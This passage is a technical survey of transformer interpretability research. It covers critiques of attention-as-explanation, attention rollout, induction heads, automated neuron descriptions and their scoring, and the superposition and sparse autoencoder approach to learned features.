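In their substitution test, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention patterns that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, the network's own pattern emphasised "waste". They constructed a pattern that emphasised "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. For many texts they found almost completely different patterns that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. Shuffling the attention weights at random also often made little difference. Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in the medical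 record are enough to determine the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the conclusion drawn from the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, and the trained network might never have produced such patterns. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many different weightings will give the same result.

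Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the tasks needed attention. On a news-topic task, their network's F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with learned attention. They dropped tasks like this one because attention can't explain predictions it doesn't contribute to. They then trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while using attention patterns as different as possible from the original ones. This was possible, but for most tasks the patterns could not differ as much as the hand-made substitutes did without changing the predictions.

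As a further test, they gave each set of attention weights to a simpler model that processed every word separately:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original network's attention weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, so they contained information about the words that the original network had learned in training. Weights from the network trained to attend differently did much worse than the original network's on three of the four tasks and equally well on the fourth.

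Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights in such networks are a poor guide to which words a prediction depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are not arbitrary, and that hand-made substitutes are weak evidence against them. But they also trained equally accurate models whose attention weights were quite different, and they caution against treating any one pattern as the only faithful explanation.

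Neither paper tested a large language model, but a newer result suggests that the caution still applies. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model that sometimes produced a word after being told not to. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the mention of the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The average attention pattern therefore could not distinguish failures from successes, although averaging over heads could hide a difference in one of them.

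### Weighting by the moved vector

One repair is to include the moved vector in the score. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiply the attention weight by the length of this vector:

size(i, j) = weight(i, j) × ‖W_O W_V x(j)‖

They applied this to BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put large weights on commas, full stops and the separator token that marks the end of a passage. By the new measure, these tokens contributed little. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave it more weight tended to move shorter vectors from it. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06. BERT also moved shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones, a difference that the weights alone hardly showed.

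However, scoring by length ignores direction. If the vector moved from "near" is long but at right angles to the direction that separates "have" from "has", it contributes nothing to this choice. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, yet both get high scores. Grad-ELLM accounts for direction by multiplying by the gradient of the target, but it still scores positions rather than words.

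### Combining patterns across layers

Attention rollout tries to trace each position back to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's heads, then average the result with the identity matrix I, which represents what the residual stream carries forward. They multiply the matrices for all layers:

rollout = A(L) × … × A(2) × A(1), where A = 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × I

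Suppose, using invented numbers, that in layer 1 "near" puts 0.8 of its attention on "secretaries" and 0.2 on itself, while "cars" attends only to itself. In layer 2, "cars" puts 0.9 on "near", 0.1 on itself and none on "secretaries". Rollout halves the 0.9 and the 0.8 and multiplies the results, so "secretaries" gets 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. "Near" gets 0.27 and "cars" gets 0.55.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on verb number, with inputs such as "the key to the cabinets". They used a six-layer bidirectional classifier, not a language model. They also tested attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest possible flow from a position back to each word. The table gives rank correlations with two other kinds of token score. One of these, blank-out, replaces one word at a time with an unknown-word token.

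| Final layer | Verb number, blank-out | Verb number, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout looks much better than raw attention in the final layer. But raw attention in the first layer, before positions had mixed, already reached 0.69 and 0.53 on the verb task. On a sentiment model, the scores from all the methods were almost unrelated to the gradients.

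Rollout also becomes less specific with depth. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, studied small transformers that predict a person's age from blood measurements and other health data. As they multiplied in more layers, the rows of the rollout matrix grew more alike, so every position appeared to draw on the inputs in nearly the same proportions. They note that rollout omits the value-output path and the feed-forward layers, and don't treat it as a faithful attribution.

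In a model that reads from left to right, rollout is also biased towards early tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Suppose a text has two tokens and the second always splits its attention equally between them. Each layer multiplies the second token's weight on itself by 0.75, which leaves only 3% after 12 layers. Rollout then assigns 97% to the first token, regardless of what the vectors moved by attention contain. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can see.

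### Induction heads

A pattern on one text is local evidence. To give a head a general role, researchers need a rule that predicts where it attends and what it writes on texts they haven't yet examined. The best-studied role is induction, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Consider the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt":

1. At "Sally", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and adds the information that it was "Aunt".
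2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches keys that contain this information, so the head attends to "Sally".
3. The value-output path adds a vector that raises the logit of "Sally".

A model with one attention layer can't do this, because the match in step 2 depends on what step 1 wrote.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the attended token's logit. The tokens are random so that the model can't have memorised the sequence.

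Olsson and colleagues also made the broader claim that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They considered the evidence strong and causal for small models without feed-forward layers, but mainly correlational for large models. In large models, induction heads appeared during training at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improved, so another change at that moment could be responsible for the improvement.

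Later work added interventions on larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removed the 1% and 3% of heads that scored highest for matching earlier tokens, and concluded that induction heads are essential for learning from a few examples.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or concepts, in addition to those that copy single tokens. They showed that the heads that copy words or concepts are responsible for tasks such as translating words. When they ablated the heads that copy single tokens, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

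### Retrieval heads and attention sinks

A retrieval head brings a fact from far back in a long prompt to the position where the model uses it. One way to find such heads is to record attention during a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence containing a password in a long prompt. A head scores highly if it usually attends most to the password token that the model is about to write. The question should share few words with the hidden sentence, because otherwise an induction head could find the password by matching the repeated words.

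An attention sink is a token that receives much of a head's attention when the head has nothing relevant to move. The attention weights must sum to one, so they cannot all be zero. In models that read from left to right, the sink is often the first token, because every position can attend to it. The separator token has a similar role in BERT, where Kobayashi and colleagues interpret its large weights and short vectors as a way for a head to do nothing.

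The sink still affects the head's output, because it keeps weight away from other tokens. Suppose a head puts 0.95 on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the output, and 0.01 on each of five others. If the first token disappears and the scores stay the same, the other five get 0.20 each, so the head adds 20 times as much of their moved vectors.

Each role calls for a score over many varied texts and a prediction about what happens without the head:

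| Role | Score over many texts | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Weight on the token that followed an earlier match | Less exact copying, including of random tokens |
| Retrieval | How often the head attends most to the source of the answer | Lost facts, but fluent text |
| Attention sink | Weight on the first token, and length of its moved vector | Little change on texts where the head parks |
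| Subject number | Weight on the subject, and effect of its moved vector on the verb | More agreement errors after an attractor |

For comparison, the same number of randomly chosen heads should have a smaller effect.

A head's weights can also suggest its role without any input text. Feldhus and Kopf describe MAPS, a method that combines a head's matrices with the vocabulary to show which output tokens the head would promote for each input token. For example, it can measure how strongly a head maps countries to their capitals, but it doesn't show when the head attends to a country. The lenses from the previous section can also turn a head's output on a particular text into words.

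### HeadVis and heads with several jobs

A head chosen for its behaviour on one task may do something else most of the time. HeadVis, an interactive tool that Anthropic released in May 2026, displays a head's strongest examples from a large sample of ordinary text. It also measures properties such as the head's average attention weight on literal induction matches. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used the tool on Claude Haiku 3.5.

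One induction head matches rhymes by vowel sound instead of matching identical tokens. From "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. A score that counts only literal matches misses this kind of induction.

Earlier work had identified another head that measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attended between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, and found a separate cluster for each behaviour. When they then tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in the examples.

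A head can serve several functions because its output has many dimensions. It can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, and later layers can process them separately. A feed-forward neuron has only one output vector, so if it responded to both years and line breaks, other neurons would have to supply the information that distinguishes them.

A head that appears to do different things in different tasks may also have a single role. Luger and colleagues examined a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, and none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to copy whatever the context had marked as relevant, including in dialogues and sentiment tasks. They suspect that this is one general behaviour, but they lack a description precise enough to test on every example.

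The hardest case is a head that attends to items that do not belong together. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as being in one country, but one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's behaviour was much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had added information about Zambia at "a", so the head was responding to information that is not visible in the token itself. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They think they have found only part of what the head does.

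The ordinary text showed that the 98% result was not conclusive, but it would have been hard to interpret without the constructed sentences. Researchers can do part of this work on open models too. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

HeadVis can also break down a single attention score, using a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few learned features. If feature p has activation a(p) and direction v(p), the score between two positions becomes a sum over pairs:

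score = Σ a(p) × a(q) × (W_Q v(p)) · (W_K v(q)) + remaining terms

Here p runs over the features at the position that attends, and q over those at the position it attends to. The remaining terms cover constants and whatever the features fail to capture. The scores from the first table could break down like this, with a feature for "verb due next" at the last position (invented numbers and features):

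| Key feature that "verb due next" pairs with | Score for "secretaries" | Score for "cars" |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Start of the subject | 1.7 | 0 |
| Follows a preposition | 0 | −0.6 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The head gives "secretaries" ten times the weight of "cars" because the score for "secretaries" is 2.3 higher. The "noun" pair adds a lot to both scores, but the gap comes from the other two named pairs.

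Kamath and colleagues found that, on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that copied "Sally" responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so the model used more than a literal match. When they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names.

The method also explains a case that looking at features alone had not explained. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" fed into both answers, but through different heads. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it did not. Changing the colour features in these heads' queries from yellow to red flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded to correct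 and incorrect sums such as "18+5=23", so their role is not limited to colours. Methods that trace circuits with fixed attention patterns cannot show why one group became active rather than the other.

To identify the heads that matter for a connection between a source feature s and a target feature t, Kamath and colleagues compute a loading for each head:

loading = a(s) × a(t) × v(t) · (W_O W_V v(s)) × weight

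This combines the attention weight with the moved vector, as in the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but measures the effect on a feature instead of a logit.

Feature pairs explain scores more directly than they explain attention weights. A pair that adds 1.0 to the score of every token changes no weight, because only differences between scores matter. A full explanation of the weights therefore has to cover the tokens that received little weight, and Kamath and colleagues still look for these effects by hand. Their analysis of induction also leaves out position, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead split the space in which queries and keys meet into a few readable parts, each of which produces a high score when the query and key align within it.

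Individual heads are also hard to test because other heads can compensate for them. Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one takes over. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

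## Describing what a feed-forward neuron responds to and writes

After an attention head has copied the subject's number to "cars", feed-forward neurons at that position can turn it into a preference for "have". They are easier to interpret than heads in one way, because each neuron has one activation per token and one fixed output vector. A full description of a neuron covers both the texts that make it fire and the words whose scores its output vector raises or lowers.

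### A procedure for one neuron

1. Run the model over a large and varied body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the excerpts with the highest peaks.
2. If the neuron is gated, keep a second set of excerpts with the most negative activations.
3. Write a short description of what the excerpts in each set have in common.
4. Use the description alone to predict activations on new text, then compare. Include near misses, such as plural nouns that are not the subject.
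5. Multiply the output vector by the model's output matrix, and list the words with the highest and lowest results. For negative activations, swap the two lists.

The last step is the logit lens applied to one neuron, so it works poorly in early layers.

Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after a plural subject and −1.5 after a singular one, and that each unit of activation adds 0.3 to "have" minus "has". It contributes 0.6 in the plural sentence and −0.45 in the singular one, which favours the correct verb in both cases. Its highest activations would all come from plural subjects, so a reader who looked only at those would miss its effect after singular subjects.

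*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B in which a neuron's most positive and most negative excerpts are easier to interpret together than separately. The most positive excerpts mention the east coast and the eastern Sierra, while the most negative ones mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

### Key-value memories

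Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the view behind this procedure. They treat a neuron's input vector as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector as the value that the layer retrieves when the key matches. An ungated layer computes

output = Σ f(x · key(i)) × value(i), summed over all neurons i

where f is a curve such as ReLU. To test the idea, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and picked ten random neurons from each layer. For each neuron, graduate students read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the excerpts often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a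 topic, such as television shows.

Geva and colleagues compared the word that each neuron's output vector, or value, promoted most with the word that came next in the neuron's top excerpt. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. A uniform random guess would match 0.0004% of the time. This baseline is lenient because a few common words make up much of English text, but the rise across layers still suggests that late neurons often link a pattern to its likely continuation.

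A single neuron rarely determines a prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. An output vector that promotes "have" is therefore one of many contributions to the prediction.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had annotators read the 30 words that each output vector promoted most and mark those that belonged to a recognisable group, such as pronouns or food and drink. The annotators assigned 55% of the words to such a group for the Wikipedia model and 37% for GPT-2. For random vectors with similar statistics, the figures were 23% and 16%, so people see some patterns even in lists of words that have none.

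The 2022 study also changed GPT-2's output by fixing the activations of ten neurons at 3. The researchers chose neurons whose output vectors promoted words such as "safe" and "thank". On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. When a toxicity classifier chose the ten neurons instead, the share fell only to 52.7%. The word lists were useful for choosing which neurons to fix, but the result depended heavily on whether the researchers or the classifier read them.

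A neuron in a gated layer has two input vectors, one for the gate and one for the up value, so it has no single key, and different inputs can produce the same activation. A gate of 1.0 with an up value of 1.9 gives 1.39, and so does a gate of −1.3 with an up value of −5.0. Excerpts with equal activations may therefore contain different patterns, and sorting them by the sign of the gate can separate them. Activations in gated models can also be strongly negative, so Geva and colleagues' 2022 conclusion that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words may not hold for these models.

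### Automated descriptions and their scores

The 2022 annotators needed 8.5 minutes per output vector. At that speed, one person working without a break would need more than seven years for the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to GPT-4. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the method, GPT-4 read five top excerpts of 64 tokens each and wrote a description. A second call to GPT-4, which saw only the description, predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other texts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted activations p and actual ones a:

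score = Σ (p − mean p)(a − mean a) / √( Σ (p − mean p)² × Σ (a − mean a)² )

Here are two descriptions of a neuron that responds to plural subjects (all numbers invented):

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted from "plural nouns" | Predicted from "plural subjects" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| secretaries | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cars | 0 | 10 | 0 |

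For "plural nouns", the top of the fraction is 50 and the two sums of squares are 120 and 62, so the score is 50 / √7,440 = 0.58. For "plural subjects", the score is 70 / √4,960 = 0.99. The difference comes entirely from "cars". If the test text contained no plural noun except the subject, both descriptions would score 0.99.

The first results were modest. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 of them, less than 1% of the total, scored 0.8 or more. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Some neurons may not have an accurate short description, because they are polysemantic or respond to a pattern that people have no word for.

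Choi and colleagues changed both halves of the method a year later. They marked the strongly activating tokens in each excerpt instead of listing a number after every token, which made the text easier for the describing model to read. They then sampled 25 descriptions per neuron and kept the one with the best score, because scores vary widely between attempts. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

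Scoring so many candidates with a large model would have been too slow, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly. They described positive and negative activations separately. The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The comparison favoured the automatic method, which chose from 25 attempts while the expert wrote about three. The scoring model had also been trained on descriptions in the automatic style. With a scoring model without this training, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. Changing only the scorer therefore lowered the scores of the same descriptions by more than a third, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) similarly attributes most of the variation in such scores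 to choices in the pipeline.

A trained scorer can also predict activations fairly well without using the description, for example by learning that neurons rarely fire on "the" and often fire on rare nouns. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) controls for this by training the same scorer with the description left blank. Only the improvement over that control is evidence for the description.

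Later work added tests that depend less on a scorer's guesses, which Feldhus and Kopf group in their 2025 survey. Some tests collect texts that do and don't fit the description, then measure how well the neuron's activation separates them. Others alter the activation and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. Newer methods also allow several descriptions for one neuron. Feldhus and Kopf note that most automatic measures still test correlation rather than cause.

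### Descriptions of the strongest activations

The excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly are a small and unusual sample of what it does. Choi and colleagues chose them because they often give useful insights, but noticed that neurons with high attribution scores for an output sometimes had activations below the range that the descriptions covered. In an invented example, a neuron might reach 9 on "parties" in contracts and 1.5 on every other plural subject. Its description would be about legal language, so someone studying "The secretaries near the cars" would probably ignore it, although a steady 1.5 could affect the model's choice of verb. Sampling excerpts from the middle of the activation range as well would show that the neuron also responds to other plural subjects.

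High scores do not rule out such errors. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the roughly 1,700 OpenAI descriptions that scored at least 0.8 and built new test sentences for each. The neurons fired on only 64% of the examples that matched their descriptions, and only half of the texts that made them fire matched those descriptions. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week", for instance, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within this group, descriptions with higher original scores did not do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

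The original score rarely detects that a description is too broad, because it uses five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of its examples. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.05%, so the error almost never affects the score. Choi and colleagues used 20 top excerpts and five random ones, which has the same problem. Writing test sentences from the description fixes this, because half of them then contain "2001".

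### Descriptions that change with the dataset

The choice of corpus can change the apparent meaning of a neuron altogether. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of several neurons in four datasets. Here are the patterns for neuron 221 in three of them:

| Dataset | What the top sentences had in common |
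|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Asking what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Historical events, opening with a date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag |

The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, though anyone using only one dataset would have had a clear and convincing description of the neuron.

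They also repeated the exercise with random directions in the same space. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, in 27 of 33 sets for random directions, and in 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the extreme end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences. Each dataset also covers its own region of the space, which explains why the cluster changes from one dataset to the next.

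These "neurons" were entries of BERT's final sentence vector, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer, so the figures may not apply to feed-forward neurons. Still, students in the 2020 key-value study found a pattern for every key but never looked at random directions as a control. Finding a pattern in the top excerpts is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role. A pattern would be stronger evidence if it persisted across several corpora and was clearer than the patterns for random directions in the same layer.

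### From firing to effect

Even an accurate description of when a neuron fires does not explain its effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Its output could signal to later layers that a capital letter is likely to come next, or it could be used to count sentences.

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether neurons affect a model's output as their descriptions predict. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If a neuron described as responding to years represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for another year should change the answer to the year after that one. They found little or no such effect for the descriptions they tested. This is evidence against the claim that one neuron represents the concept on its own, but a neuron that represents it jointly with many others would also fail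 the test.

One response is to describe a neuron's output separately. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the describing model the words a part promotes along with the excerpts that activate it most strongly. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt for the texts that activate a neuron and another for the continuations it promotes or suppresses on a particular set of prompts.

Promoted words may not be enough to describe a neuron either. In the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic examined learned features from a transcoder, a second model that imitates feed-forward layers with more readable parts. Two of these features fired on the word "green" in a question about the colour of grass, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second changed nothing. The second feature fed into later features for colour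 codes in web pages. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To see whether this generalised, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have the effect. A rank of 0 means it always put the right one first, and random ordering would average 0.5:

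| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right one |
|---|---|
| Top excerpts | 0.457 |
| Top excerpts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top excerpts and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top excerpts alone did little better than chance. The words a feature promotes hardly helped, because they reflect only its direct effect on the output, and much of its effect passes through later layers. The test was deliberately hard because the features in each group looked alike, and it used only ten groups. It tested learned features, but Goel and colleagues expect the approach to work for any part of a model that writes a vector to the residual stream, including neurons. Applying the approach to the agreement neuron means checking both whether the neuron's output vector favours "have" and which later neurons respond to that vector.

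### Searching from a concept

Someone who wants the neurons for plural subjects could search several hundred thousand descriptions for "plural", but would miss every neuron with a poor description. Concept-first search starts with examples of the concept instead. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, apply it to GPT-2 large in four steps:

1. Run 2,000 examples of the concept through the model, and average the final-layer vectors over all tokens and examples.
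2. Feed this average back into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token.
3. Remove each neuron in turn, pass the changed vector from its layer straight to the output, and add up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a list of words related to the concept.
4. Keep the neurons with the largest totals.

Because one vector represents all the examples, the search tests each neuron once instead of once per example. However, no text produces that vector as an embedding, and the direct route to the output ignores the effects of later layers. Because the score uses an absolute value, it also doesn't distinguish neurons that suppress the listed words from neurons that promote them.

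For gender, they used short biographies and looked for neurons that affected words such as "he" and "king" more than "she" and "queen", or the reverse. They then measured how often the model gave more probability to words of the right gender:

| Neurons removed | Men's biographies | Women's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 male | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female | 97.6% | 13.9% |
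| 11 female | 96.5% | 2.9% |

The effect is large and selective, and the model's accuracy on the other gender shows that it still worked. But these results do not show that the neurons hold a concept of gender. The search selected neurons for their effect on gendered words, so it could have found neurons that write "he" or "she" regardless of why the model chooses one.

A test with 561 pairs of sentences about Indian stereotypes is harder to interpret. The intact model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of pairs. Removing one male and one female neuron reduced this to 50.6%, which Kavuri and colleagues interpreted as the removal of bias. However, a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score about 50%.

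The hate-speech result is the weakest. Removing the top ten neurons cut the average probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences to about 0.0005%. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess would give the correct one 0.002%, roughly four times as much. The removal may therefore have damaged the model generally instead of erasing one concept. The ten sentences also came from the 2,000 used to define the concept. Running the same ablation on neutral sentences, and removing ten random neurons from the same layers, would help distinguish general damage from the loss of one concept.

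## Whether single neurons are the right units

Collecting a neuron's top excerpts and promoted words makes sense only if single neurons do things that people can describe. From 2023, many researchers decided that most neurons don't, and studied learned features instead. Several studies from late 2026 argue that these researchers gave up on neurons too early.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

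The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to an image classifier and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, in the image classifier ResNet50, that was highly active on pictures of lipstick and wild boars. Neurons in language models also appeared polysemantic, and in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

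The usual explanation is superposition. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose two gated neurons represent three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart (all numbers invented):

plural subject = (1, 0)

legal text = (−0.5, 0.87)

French = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read each concept by taking the dot product with its direction and setting negative results to zero:

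| Concepts in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Plural readout | Legal readout | French readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plural and legal | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts are correct whenever only one concept is present, even though neuron 1 responds to all three. When two concepts occur together, each is read out at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. If each concept occurs independently at 1% of tokens, two or more coincide at only about 0.03% of tokens, so the overlap rarely causes errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits Elhage and colleagues with showing in toy models in 2022 that superposition is an efficient strategy when concepts are sparse. The survey still calls polysemanticity a pervasive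 challenge.

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is only one possible cause of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three others, the simplest being rotation. If two neurons represent two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles and do not interfere. Activation functions such as SiLU discourage this arrangement because they act on each neuron separately. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, this concentrates meaning in single neurons to some extent but does not eliminate polysemantic ones.

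### Learned features

If superposition is the cause, a second model might recover the original concepts. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations x and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc × x + b)

x̂ = Σ f(j) × d(j), summed over all features j

where f(j) is the strength of feature j and d(j) is its direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f(j)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features so that only a few are active at once. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can replace the layer.

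Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind test, a human evaluator rated the features much more interpretable than the neurons. Researchers still train autoencoders to find such features in new models, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, lists sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

But learned features leave out part of what the model does. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the real activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes next-token prediction as poor as that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make prediction even worse. The compute figures are extrapolations from scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied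 that the right curve is hard to find.

Feature splitting is another fault. A larger autoencoder often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, so "plural subject" might become "plural people", "plural objects" and "plural organisations". The number of features therefore depends on the size the researcher chose. In a related fault, absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature activates instead. If a feature for "secretaries" absorbed that word from the plural feature, the plural feature would not activate on the running sentence, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the plural.

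Many features also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in these starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close match in the other transcoder.

A feature can be readable without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens had activated them. In many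 settings, these judgements scored nearly the same for random networks as for trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

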